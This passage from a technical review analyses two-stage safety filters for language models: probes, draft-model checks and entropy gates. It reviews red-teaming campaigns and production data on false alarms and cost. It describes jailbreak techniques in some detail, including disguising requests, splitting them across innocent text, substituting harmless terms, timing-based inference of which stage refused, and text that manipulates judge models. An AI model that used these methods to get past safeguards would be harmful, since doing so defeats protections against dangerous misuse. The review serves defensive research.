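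In the two-stage version, the probe scored every exchange and sent the suspicious ones to the small classifier, and the filter based its final decision on the average of the probe and classifier logits. This stopped more of the recorded attacks than the small classifier did by itself, with about a hundredth of the compute. The classifier uses nearly all the compute, so a hundredfold saving implies that it ran on only about 1% of the material. Anthropic's later system escalated about 5.5% of live traffic, and at that rate the saving would be closer to eighteenfold.

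The result also sets an upper limit on confident misses, the attacks that scored too low for escalation. The small classifier let through slightly fewer attacks than the probe's 1.4%, and the two-stage filter let through fewer still, so confident misses can have been no more than about 1.4% of the exchanges. For GuardChain on unfamiliar sources, that share was 51% to 60%. The comparison somewhat favors the probe, which covered a single subject, used the model's answer as well as the prompt, and was trained on similar attacks. The 1.4% may also count exchanges in which the model refused or gave a useless answer, in which case the share of truly harmful answers missed would be higher. Even so, the gap is wide enough that the choice of primary detector must matter a great deal.

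### Probes as first stages

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study from 2025, compared several low-compute first stages, each in front of the same compute-heavy second stage. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get help with biological weapons. All the detectors judged only the prompt. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 dangerous questions in various disguises, some of a kind absent from training, and 2,500 recorded red-team prompts that had received a harmful answer.

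The experiments tested three probes. The first averaged the activations over the whole prompt and did worse than the smallest language model in the test, because a short dangerous passage has little effect on the average of a long prompt. The second scored each token, kept a running average and took its highest value. The third appended a question asking whether the text contained dangerous biological information and read the activations at the end of that question. The second and third probes performed between classifiers that use 2% and 9% of the compute needed to run the protected model. Retraining only the protected model's last layer worked better still, about as well as a separate classifier that uses 25% of that compute.

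As first stages, the running-average probe and the retrained layer both beat the small language models, and each reduced the cost of the whole filter more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. Which was better depended on the budget. The total cost per harmless prompt is:

total cost = first-stage cost + f × second-stage cost

where f is the share of harmless prompts that the filter escalates. The study puts the probe at 0.1% of the second stage's cost and the retrained layer at 4.25% (illustrative values, since Anthropic keeps the real ones confidential). With a budget of 5%, the probe leaves enough to escalate 4.9% of harmless prompts, but the retrained layer leaves enough for only 0.75%. Below that budget, the weaker but cheaper detector made the better first stage.

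The two-stage filter was sometimes slightly more accurate than the large classifier used on every prompt. The gain came from fewer false alarms, since the first stage can only clear prompts and can't itself catch more attacks. Suppose the large classifier wrongly flags 100 harmless prompts, and the probe clears 40 of them while also clearing 1% of attacks. The developer can then lower the large classifier's threshold until false alarms return to 100, and the extra attacks this catches may outnumber those the probe cleared. This works only if the two detectors raise false alarms on different prompts, which is how Cunningham and colleagues explain the gain. Their harmless test set included many prompts that only sound dangerous, so the benefit on everyday traffic may differ.

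The 2025 study also shows that a detector's performance on prompts like its training data can be a poor predictor of its performance on new disguises. The detectors made by retraining a large model's last layers had error measures similar to those of much smaller models on prompts like those used in training, but did far better on the test prompts. The researchers think the large model helped the detectors generalise. This result is more encouraging than the collapse Wang and colleagues saw in their probes, which had far less training data.

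No one attacked these filters directly. The recorded red-teaming came from people who were attacking other Claude models and knew nothing about the probes. Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers may learn to write harmful requests that the weak first stage confidently judges harmless.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tests probes trained to detect "high-stakes" interactions, in which an error could significantly harm the user. It reports that the probes did about as well as medium-sized language models given the same task, with a mean AUROC above 0.91 on realistic data unlike the synthetic training examples. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random high-stakes interaction above a random low-stakes one. The paper proposes using the probes' flags to decide which interactions get a slower analysis that takes more compute.

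This first stage resembles OpenAI's subject filter more than a harm detector. A question about a medicine can be high-stakes without being malicious, so a rewording that hides only the user's purpose might leave the score high. But an average AUROC is a poor guide to how a filter would perform at a low escalation rate. For this reason, the 2025 Anthropic study compared detectors only at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10% instead of using ordinary AUROC.

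### Judging a trial answer

The protected model's answer may reveal the real request behind a disguised prompt, but producing that answer takes time and money. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, propose a cheap substitute. A tiny language model writes 20 trial answers to the prompt, and Llama Guard 2 judges each one together with the prompt. If it judges more than 15% of them unsafe (at least four of the 20), the filter blocks the prompt before it reaches the protected model. The trial answers don't have to be good, because the user never sees them.

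The idea relies on the tendency of jailbreaks made for one model to work on others. The researchers generated 30,000 jailbreak prompts against three large models and ran them on six small ones. Ordinary prompts almost never led a small model to write anything unsafe, while jailbreak prompts often did in at least some attempts. The filter can therefore treat unsafe output as a sign of a jailbreak even if it appears in only some attempts.

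When a 125-million-parameter model wrote the trial answers, the share of missed attacks was on average 32.4% lower than when Llama Guard 2 read only the prompt. It was on average 17.4% lower than when the same guard read the protected model's real answer, probably because 20 trial answers give the guard more chances to detect harm than one real answer. The results varied widely between cases, with standard deviations of 33% for the first comparison and 45% for the second.

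Much of the gain came from the prompts that look least like paraphrases. Compared with the guard that read only the prompt, misses fell by 57% for GCG, which adds strings of characters found by a search program, but by only 7.7% for AutoDAN, which evolves more readable prompts. AutoDAN's prompts were also less likely to work on the small models, so the trial answers revealed harm less often.

Creative paraphrase could be harder still. If a reader asks for a farewell letter from the murderer, a tiny model that was not trained on the novel will write one that reveals nothing. It may not manage a crossword at all if the reader asks for one that spells out the murderer's name. The trial model must be capable enough to interpret the disguised request and produce something recognisably harmful, and a more capable model costs more to run.

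On ordinary questions, the filter was right 98% of the time, the same as Llama Guard 2 given only the prompt. (An appendix gives 95% accuracy at a threshold of 20%, which should produce fewer false alarms than 15%, so the 98% may be a little high.) The publisher's second check was earlier assumed to have the same 2% error rate, which was tolerable in the grey zone but not on all traffic. But harmless requests in the zone are harder to judge than ordinary ones, so the real error rate there would probably be higher.

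Cai and colleagues ran their safeguard on every prompt, but its speed would suit a second check. It rejected attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 seconds for the guard that read only the prompt. Waiting for the real answer took far longer, up to 334 seconds with one large model, because the model had to finish writing first. A commercial service answers much faster, so the 97% time saving the paper reports for one large model wouldn't apply there.

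An attacker who knew about the safeguard would look for a prompt that works on the protected model and fails on the tiny one. The paper writes this goal as a quantity for the attacker to minimise:

−log p(protected model) + λ × log p(trial model)

Each p is the probability that the given model writes the harmful text, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to evading the trial model. The researchers argue that such a search would be difficult because the two models divide text into different tokens, but they didn't run one. Their argument applies to programs that adjust a prompt token by token. A person who rewords a request by hand needs only a disguise that the larger model understands and the smaller one doesn't, whether or not the models share a vocabulary.

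### A gate that looks for changes in uncertainty

A first stage can also save compute by looking for signs of tampering and leaving the guard model to judge harm. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for adversarial suffixes, text that a program has tuned to break a model's refusals and added to the end of a request. As the model reads a prompt, it predicts each next token. The entropy of each prediction measures the model's uncertainty, and a suffix tends to raise the entropy and keep it high.

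Their detector compares each entropy value with the typical value in the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions to the model, and divides the difference by the typical spread there. This gives a standardised value Zₜ, from which the detector keeps a running total that never goes below zero:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ)

The score is the highest total reached. A brief spike soon cancels out, but ten tokens in a row with a value of 1 add 10 to the total. If the score reaches a threshold, the filter calls Llama Guard and blocks the prompt only if Llama Guard also classifies it as unsafe.

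The test used 17,297 prompts, of which 724 contained an adversarial suffix. The table compares two versions of Llama Guard with and without the entropy gate.

| Guard | Recall alone | Recall with gate | Precision alone | Precision with gate | Guard calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 85% | 82% | 77% | 81% | 42.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 67% | 65% | 81% | 81% | 33.8% |

For the first version, the gate lost roughly 22 attacks and avoided about 45 false alarms. Because both stages must agree, the gate can't catch more attacks, but it can reduce false alarms and compute. The savings are modest compared with those from Anthropic's probe, since the guard still examined more than half of the prompts. They are also somewhat overstated, because Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose the thresholds on the same prompts they used to measure the savings, picking those that saved the most calls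 without lowering the rounded F1 score. The savings were 22.3% and 16.7% at the thresholds with the highest exact F1.

The gate's design makes it likely to miss reworded requests. The researchers observe that ordinary user text, whether malicious or normal, has an entropy pattern similar to the system prompt's, so only the suffix stands out. A fluent paraphrase without a suffix should therefore leave the running total low, and the filter would pass it without calling Llama Guard. It would also pass many plainly worded harmful requests that Llama Guard alone would have caught. An operator who wanted the gate's savings would need a second route to the guard model, such as a primary detector that scores harm and escalates its own borderline cases.

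## Red-teaming of two-stage filters

A fixed set of test prompts doesn't measure how well a filter holds up against a person who reads the refusal, changes something and tries again. Recorded attacks also come mostly from people who were attacking some other system, so they may not include the wordings that would defeat a particular filter. Xin and colleagues' small test of an adaptive attack gave a first sign of how much retrying matters, and red-teaming campaigns against complete filters provide much more evidence.

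### Retrying after a refusal

Sending the same request again sometimes works, because a language model's answers vary. As a baseline, Luo and Han sent plain harmful requests to six models with no added defences. On average, at least one attempt succeeded for 23% of requests after five attempts and for 37% after 80. If all the requests had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the figure after 80 attempts would have been 98%. Repetition alone therefore rarely works on requests that a model reliably refuses.

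Someone who learns from refusals can get past the filter more often, and needs only one mistake from either stage. Suppose a reader asks the publisher's assistant for the murderer's farewell letter, and the second check refuses the request. The reader tries puzzles instead and eventually finds a format that the primary detector scores at 0.05. That format may work for every novel in the catalogue, in which case the share of confident misses for this reader could be close to 100%, instead of the 15% in the earlier worked example.

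A universal jailbreak is a method that works for most or all questions on a subject. It is more dangerous than a wording that happens to work for one question because attackers can reuse it many times once they find it.

Live testing can also find faults outside the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks, however good the classifiers were. A developer who only runs the classifiers on a file of prompts would miss these bugs. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes developers testing safeguards both separately and together. Separate tests show which component is weak, while combined tests can expose problems that appear only when the components interact.

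### Eight questions and a rubric

For each filter they tested, Cunningham and colleagues gave red-teamers access to a protected Claude model and eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The red-teamers had to find one strategy that produced detailed answers to all eight. They reported how long each attack took to develop, and Anthropic paid them according to the number of questions answered. The maximum payment was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign.

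Language models graded the answers. For each question, they built a rubric, a list of important information, from the answers of models without safeguards, then checked which items the red-teamer had obtained. An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half as many rubric items as an unprotected model's answer. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that succeeds on more than five of the eight questions.

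Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a subject, but its results count only attacks that succeeded on all eight questions. The paper uses this stricter standard when it says that nobody has found a universal jailbreak for the production system. Red-teamers did find one high-risk vulnerability in that system, which must have drawn answers to at least six questions and so seems to meet the looser definition.

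Grading by detail matters because a disguise can make the answer worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its score fell to 49% under one attack that split up the question and disguised the answer, and to 32.3% under another. Random guessing would score 25%. Some disguises therefore greatly reduce the model's ability, but the gap between the two results suggests that others may reduce it much less.

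### Reading the answer with the prompt

Anthropic's older filter used one classifier for the prompt and another that read only the answer. Red-teamers got past the prompt classifier by spreading a harmful request across text that looked innocent. They got past the answer classifier by having the model paraphrase its answer, either by writing in metaphors or by replacing sensitive terms with harmless ones.

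Suppose a reader gives each character in a novel the name of a flower and asks the publisher's assistant which flower belongs in prison. The answer "the tulip" is obviously a spoiler when read with the prompt, but a classifier given only the answer would label it harmless.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It judges the prompt alone, then the answer in small batches as the model writes it, using the whole conversation as context. Checking the answer also helps with scattered requests, because the model often reassembles the pieces when it starts to answer. The exchange classifier needed no special training, since the classifier the researchers already used for prompts worked well when they gave it the answer too.

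In a two-stage filter, a primary detector that reads the answer as well as the prompt has more than one chance to escalate. It may confidently miss the harm in a disguised prompt, scoring it 0.05, but the score can still rise into the grey zone if the detector recognises the harm as the answer begins to reveal it.

Seeing the prompt may not fully explain why the new filter did better in red-teaming. Its classifier, built from Claude Haiku 3.5, was also larger than the model that read the answers in the old filter, and the larger size alone might have improved the result.

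### Four systems compared

The researchers then tested a pair of two-stage filters, a cascade and a production system. The cascade screens every exchange with the extra-small text classifier described earlier and uses the small one as the second check. The production system uses an activation probe as the first check instead.

The table shows high-risk vulnerabilities, the rate per million red-teaming queries with an exact 95% interval, and how many attacks answered all eight questions.

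| Filter | Protected model | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million (95% interval) | Answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 (10.0–32.0) | 4 |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 (1.1–32.0) | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 (2.9–20.5) | 0 |
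| Probe-first production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 (0.1–28.1) | 0 |

The intervals are based on a Poisson distribution, which assumes that vulnerabilities are rare, independent events. If the expected number is μ, the chance of finding one or none is e^(−μ) × (1 + μ). That chance falls to 2.5% when μ is 5.57, so 5.57 is the upper limit for a system with one discovery. Dividing this limit by 198,000 queries gives 28.1 per million. The lower limit is the value of μ at which the chance of finding at least one is 2.5%.

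All four intervals overlap, but the systems could still differ, so a direct comparison is better. Red-teamers found 14 vulnerabilities in the oldest and newest systems combined, and the newest, the production system, received 22% of the queries to the two. If both were equally vulnerable, the chance that one or none of the 14 would be in the newest would be about 15%. The data are compatible with the production system being anywhere from less than a hundredth as vulnerable per query as the old filter to 1.8 times as vulnerable.

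No other pair of systems differs reliably either. Pooling the three newer systems, which all read prompt and answer together, gives the closest thing to a clear result. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old filter's rate. If the true rates were equal, a count that low would occur about 4.5% of the time, or about 9% counting differences in either direction. This suggests that the newer filters are better, but it doesn't show that adding a second stage helped.

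Cunningham and colleagues observe that the cascade's rate matches that of the single exchange classifier. The estimates are almost identical, but they rest on only five and two vulnerabilities, so the cascade's true rate could be anywhere from one-sixth to ten times the single classifier's. An operator can't tell from these counts how much the first stage weakens security. The cascade also used newer classifiers, so even a precise comparison couldn't have separated the effect of the two-stage design from the effect of better models.

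More testing could settle some of this fairly soon. If red-teamers had sent the production system three times as many queries and found three vulnerabilities, its advantage over the oldest filter would have just reached the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that discoveries are independent, but one skilled person may find several related attacks, and developing one idea may take thousands of queries. The real uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the intervals suggest.

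The number of universal jailbreaks is even weaker evidence about the production system. If attacks got all eight questions answered at the same rate as against the oldest filter, four in 695,000 queries, a campaign of 198,000 queries would still find none about 32% of the time.

The time needed to find a vulnerability is another possible measure. The only vulnerability in the production system took 30 hours to find, the longest minimum time for any of the four systems. But a minimum tends to be lower when there are more discoveries, so the older filter, with 13, was likely to have a shorter one. The cascade's five vulnerabilities took an average of 33 hours to find. Attacks that answered all eight questions took an average of 27 hours against the oldest filter, and the only one against the single exchange classifier took 100 hours. These times are self-reported and come from very few attacks.

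### What changed between campaigns

The researchers replaced four of the eight questions before testing the two-stage filters. They gave participants the old questions and rubrics for practice, which probably made the later campaigns more efficient. They also raised the top payment to $35,000, added a bonus for especially detailed answers, and paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. These payment changes could have attracted better universal attacks but discouraged people from submitting partial ones.

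Participants in the later campaigns no longer had to spend credits on queries, so they may have tried more careless variations. That would lower the number of vulnerabilities found per query without making the filter any safer. To exclude people who used the access for other purposes, the researchers counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. This improves the count, but whether a user exceeds 5% depends partly on the filter being tested.

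The protected model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this made little difference, because earlier work had shown that the system's robustness depends mostly on the classifiers. This is less certain for the production system, whose probe reads the activations of the model it protects, so the probe changes with the model.

Anthropic also says that activation probes are harder to fool, since a person can more easily change what a model writes than how it represents a request internally. The low count for the production system is consistent with this. But phrasing easily swayed Wang and colleagues' probes, and one discovery in 198,000 queries doesn't rule out that people could learn to manipulate better-trained probes.

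### Attackers outside the bounty programme

The table leaves out the universal jailbreaks that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found for the two-stage cascade. Cunningham and colleagues report that this took substantial effort and automated tools. The zero in the last column therefore applies only to the programme's participants, who were less capable attackers than these experts.

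Several outside organisations tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, British and American government institutes tested the versions protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found universal jailbreaks and ways to optimise attacks automatically. Anthropic changed the architecture in response. In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

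Breaking these systems takes longer than it used to. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* puts the increase at roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, although every system tested was still vulnerable. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, which may be long enough to deter a casual user but not a well-funded group.

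*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a broader independent test, gave a more favourable result. It tested commercial models from four companies in June and July 2026, using 1,000 random combinations of 67 known jailbreak techniques and 500 combinations chosen by an experienced red-teamer. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five dangerous subjects.

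They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. For Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks and 385 of the expert's were universal. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the numbers were 18 and 231. These results cover each company's full safeguards, including the model's own training to refuse, so they don't isolate the effect of a two-stage filter. But Anthropic and OpenAI have described using such filters, and the results are at least consistent with the filters being useful.

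None of the attacks adapted to the model's responses. Timm and colleagues left out methods that search repeatedly against a live system, including the British institute's new technique, because of their cost. They note that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust systems, where fixed attacks tend to stop improving. Their test therefore misses adaptive attacks, much as a fixed dataset does, although it covers many more combinations.

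A result of zero also doesn't rule out working attacks. The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, and finding none that work in a random sample of 1,000 is compatible with a true share of up to about 0.4%, or several hundred thousand combinations. The automated grader also missed 23.6% of the successful answers in a check against human labels. If it missed the same share for the strongest attacks, it would count an attack that worked on 90% of requests as working on about 69%, below the 75% mark.

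### Concealing which stage refused

*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attack designed to defeat a pipeline's layers one at a time succeeded on 71% of questions about catastrophic weapons, where conventional attacks had always failed. The paper recommends that operators hide which component refused a request by giving every refusal the same format and response time.

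Timing matters especially in a two-stage filter because the second check adds a delay. A user can infer from a late refusal that the request fell in the grey zone. The operator can easily fix this by delaying the quick refusals. But answers to harmless requests that pass the second check will also arrive late, and hiding that difference would mean slowing down all the traffic. An operator may reasonably decide to make only the refusals uniform, which is all that McKenzie and colleagues ask for.

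They also recommend keeping the models used as filters strictly separate from publicly available ones. Someone who has a copy of the second check can practise on it privately, so the operator sees no refusals. This is a disadvantage of using a public guard model such as LlamaGuard, however well it performs on benchmarks.

The experiment could overstate the attack's strength against a commercial system, because the pipeline used fairly small models without the extensive training data behind Anthropic's classifiers, and the attacker could see which layer had refused. It could also understate the attack's strength, because the filters could block up to 15% of harmless requests, far more than a public service could accept.

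### Manipulating the second check

A second check reads text that an attacker wrote, so the attacker can target the check itself. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Attack, Different Judge* with Jev, a commercial judge that returns probabilities for questions the developer sets in advance. They compared it with five general-purpose language models and, on some tasks, with dedicated safety classifiers.

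Jev's maker, TypeSafe AI, publishes a recipe for using it as a filter. The filter passes a request if its probability of harm is below 0.35, sends it to review from 0.35 to 0.70, and blocks it at 0.70 or above. The review range is a grey zone just below the blocking threshold, except that a high severity rating turns a review into a block.

In the most successful attack on harmful requests, the researchers added a sentence that made the requested answer sound less dangerous. Of 79 harmful requests that Jev had originally flagged, 12 dropped from a block to a review and seven passed. Jev's confidence on the severity question was low for all seven, so a rule that sends uncertain verdicts to a human reviewer would have caught them. This suggests that a filter can benefit from more than one reason to escalate, since a request whose harm score has fallen below the grey zone may still look doubtful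 by another measure.

None of the seven escapes was confident, but with so few cases, the true share of confident escapes could be as high as 41%. The added sentence may also have changed what some of the requests were asking for. The same sentence reversed more than half of the blocks by two GPT models, but Li and colleagues point out that the reversals weren't necessarily mistakes, since the new request asked for a less harmful answer. They didn't test what a protected model would have written in reply.

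When the researchers sent the same requests again, the general-purpose models changed between 4.8% and 8.6% of their decisions, compared with 1.0% for Jev. A user could therefore sometimes get a different result from a general-purpose model by resubmitting a request near a threshold. An operator can prevent this by storing the verdict for identical text, but a small rewording would get around this safeguard.

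In another test, a program tried up to eight times to get each request past the filter, keeping changes that moved the verdict toward a pass. It succeeded on 5 of 50 requests against Jev and 11 of 50 against GPT-6 Astra. Showing only the decision, without probabilities, made no clear difference (4 and 14 of 50). Keeping scores secret is sensible, but this result suggests it won't stop a persistent user. Jev's speed also made the search about eight times faster, so operators of fast filters have more reason to limit each user's attempts.

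Attackers can also target the review process. When the researchers added a reassuring sentence to harmless requests, the share that three of the general-purpose models did not pass rose from 9–12% to 19–31%. Enough requests like this could fill a reviewer's queue and leave less time for harmful ones. The added sentence had little effect on Jev, which already flagged 27% of the harmless requests without it.

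On a separate task, detecting fraudulent emails, text that imitated an earlier safety verdict caused Jev to miss up to 29% of the emails it had previously flagged. The same approach never worked against Jev on harmful requests. If the second check in a two-stage filter receives the primary detector's verdict, the email result is a reason to send that verdict through a channel that users can't write to.

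Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranked but Not Stopped*, give the clearest warning about using confidence to decide what needs a second check. They gave five classifiers news articles to sort by topic and inserted text that told them which topic to choose. On four of the five, a random manipulated answer was less confident than a random normal answer to the same articles 86% to 90% of the time.

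This alarm worked badly at a realistic threshold. The researchers allowed at most 5% of normal answers to trigger it. Most normal answers had top probabilities near 1, but the least confident few had top probabilities of about 0.62 to 0.70, so the threshold had to lie in that range. A manipulated answer with a top probability of 0.80 therefore passed, even though it was less confident than a typical normal answer. On the three commercially hosted models, the alarm missed 51% to 70% of the answers changed by a plain inserted note. When the note also expressed certainty, the alarm missed 99% to 100%.

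When an article misled one model into choosing the attacker's topic, a second model given the same article chose that topic 99% to 100% of the time, and the first model chose it again every time it was asked in different words. On two of the models, an alarm that combined disagreement with low confidence missed 99% to 100% of these errors. Two classifiers that make different mistakes on ordinary inputs can therefore make the same mistake when somebody writes text to mislead them.

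The test covered news topics rather than harm, and the attacks inserted instructions rather than rewording a request. None of the prompts told the models to ignore instructions inside the articles, which probably made manipulation easier. A well-trained guard model might resist much better. But an operator who relies on confidence or disagreement to trigger a second check should test it on deliberately misleading text, at the false-alarm rate the service will use. Yao and colleagues recommend including text that claims certainty, because attackers can easily add such claims.

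## Production data on false alarms, escalation and cost

Red-teaming shows little about how a filter handles ordinary users' requests, because red-teamers send far more attacks than ordinary users do. Live traffic shows operators how many of those requests the filter refuses, how many it escalates and how much the checking costs.

Live traffic can't be used to measure how many attacks get through, because nobody has labelled the requests that passed. Suppose the publisher's filter blocks 500 of a million requests, and staff who read all 500 find 95 real attempts to get a spoiler. Recall is 95% if readers made 100 attempts in total but only 9.5% if they made 1,000, and the staff can't tell which is true because they read only the blocked requests.

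Reading a sample of the passed requests helps only a little. If 50 spoiler requests per million get through, a random sample of 10,000 passed requests will contain an average of 0.5. Even if the sample contains none, the miss rate could be as high as about 300 per million.

Even a careful reader may be unable to tell whether a filter missed a harmful request. *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, a September 2026 Tom's Guide article, reports that Anthropic cut off several researchers who had hidden their location and obscured the purpose of their work. One wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus, which can be legitimate research. Anthropic couldn't determine whether the researchers meant harm, but it closed their accounts because of the combination of sensitive research and concealment. A filter that scores one request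 at a time might never detect that combination.

### One month of Claude traffic

The most detailed public figures are for Anthropic's probe-first filter. Cunningham and colleagues ran it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 as a shadow deployment, meaning it scored real conversations but didn't act on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to a second check, and the filter flagged 0.05% for refusal. At those rates, a million exchanges would lead to about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals, so roughly one in 110 escalated exchanges would be refused.

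If the filter had refused everything the probe escalated, it would have refused 110 times as many exchanges. This is strong evidence that a second check can keep refusals rare even when the first stage escalates many exchanges. The ratio isn't evidence about recall, because it would be much the same if the second check wrongly cleared many attacks.

The final verdict on an escalated exchange depends on a weighted average of the two logits, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. When the probe's score is low, the classifier's score must therefore be very high to block the exchange. If the filter refuses at a combined score of 0.5, the classifier's score must be at least 0.84 when the probe's is 0.20, 0.97 when it is 0.05, and 0.996 when it is 0.01. Lowering the escalation threshold to catch better-disguised requests would thus help less than expected unless the weights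 changed too.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, including any real attacks. This makes little difference because nearly all traffic is harmless. Even if every flag were a mistake, the false-positive rate would still be about 0.05%. A live filter might refuse somewhat more, since people often retry after a refusal and a shadow deployment doesn't capture those retries.

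The table compares the refusal rates and compute costs of the four filters that red-teamers attacked. The costs are relative to the first filter.

| Filter | Production traffic refused | Relative compute cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 0.073% | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe-first production system | 0.050% | 3.5 |

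The production system is by far the cheapest, but it refuses about 39% more traffic than the cascade. This may be because the probe has more than half of the weight in the final score and flags more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers do. Anthropic may also have chosen a stricter threshold.

Anthropic compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% rate of the first version of its classifiers, described in 2025, a reduction of 87%. The first filter in the table has the same basic design as that version, with separate classifiers for prompts and answers, but its refusal rate is only 0.073%. If the rates are comparable, more than 90% of the improvement came before Anthropic added a second stage. They may not be fully comparable, because the traffic and the protected models changed over time.

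A public dataset can be a poor predictor of false alarms in production. Cunningham and colleagues set each of the first two filters to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but on production traffic one refused nearly twice as much as the other.

### Where the compute goes

In the cascade, the first stage costs about a third as much to run as the second. It examines all traffic, while the second stage examines about 10%. If running the second stage on one exchange costs 1, the average cost per exchange is:

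1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The first stage accounts for about 77% of this total (0.33). Halving the escalation rate would therefore reduce the total by only about 12%, and eliminating escalation would reduce it by 23%. To save much more, Anthropic needed a first stage that used less compute.

Cunningham and colleagues report that the cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The updated second-stage classifier, with its more efficient pipeline, would have given a threefold saving even if it had examined everything. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade itself, so the newer model contributed more than the two-stage design did. (The cost formula predicts a factor of 2.3 for the cascade, but its inputs are approximate.)

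The probe uses almost no compute, so the average compute per exchange falls to about 0.055, the share of exchanges that the second stage examines. This is 7.9 times less than 0.43, in line with the eightfold saving the paper reports. The production system uses about 43 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The two-stage design and the probe account for a factor of about 14, and the newer classifier and pipeline account for a factor of three.

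Anthropic estimates that the first version added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the protected model, and that the new one adds about 1% for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The second figure depends on the protected model. If a model needed a fifth as much compute as Opus 4.0, the same filter would add about 5%.

Doubling the escalation rate to 11% would raise compute overhead from 1% to only about 2%, so delay and false alarms would probably become problems before compute did.

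### Escalating by topic

OpenAI's filter escalates content by subject. According to the system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, a reasoning model compares any biology-related content with a list of biological threats and determines whether the user may see it. The filter scans users' messages, the results of external tools and GPT-5's final answer.

The card reports tests that OpenAI ran for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent. The topic classifier had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%, so about a quarter of what it escalated wasn't about biology. These false alarms take some compute and time but don't block anyone.

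The reasoning monitor had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7%, so about 35% of the content it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI deliberately favoured recall. The test was hard because it included borderline cases and successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed.

The product of the two recall figures, about 80%, isn't a good estimate of the whole filter's recall. The topic classifier's figure comes from biology conversations in general, most of them undisguised. The monitor's figure comes from unusually difficult examples, so it may understate recall on ordinary harmful requests.

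OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the current version, which also covers chemistry and cybersecurity. Several topic classifiers now run in parallel, some of them taking the protected model's activations as input. Content flagged by any classifier goes to the reasoning monitor. OpenAI says this monitor performs about as well in offline tests as the one for GPT-5.5.

SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested the combined safeguards more recently. Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. These rates include the model's own refusals and answers too empty to be useful, so they don't isolate the filter's effect.

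A topic gate has different weaknesses from a suspicion gate such as Anthropic's probe. For the publisher's assistant, a topic gate would check whether a request concerns the plot of a crime novel. It would escalate the farewell letter however innocent the request sounded, because a letter from a guilty character is plainly about the plot. But it could misclassify the coded question about which flower belongs in prison as a gardening question and let it pass.

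A topic gate that looked for chemistry could also miss the attacks in which red-teamers had Claude call chemical reagents "food flavorings". Cunningham and colleagues trained their first stage to detect jailbreak attempts, so an odd substitution might raise its score even if the subject is hidden. But that stage might give a low score to a calmly worded, professional question about a dangerous pathogen, which a topic gate would escalate.

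OpenAI's use of activations may partly solve the problem of hidden topics. To give a useful answer about "food flavorings", the protected model must identify which chemicals the user means, so its activations may reflect chemistry even when the text doesn't. This is a plausible guess until somebody measures it on disguised requests.

An operator could also combine the two gates and escalate a request if either one flags it. This would raise the escalation rate, and the topic gate would add nearly every harmless conversation about a sensitive subject. Whether those users notice depends on how often the second check makes a mistake.

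### Who gets the false alarms

A low average refusal rate can hide a high rate for one group of users. Suppose 2% of a service's traffic concerns biology, and its filter wrongly blocks 2.5% of harmless biology requests and nothing else. The overall refusal rate is 0.05%, the same as in Anthropic's shadow deployment. Yet a biologist who sends 100 harmless biology requests has a 92% chance of at least one refusal, if the errors are independent.

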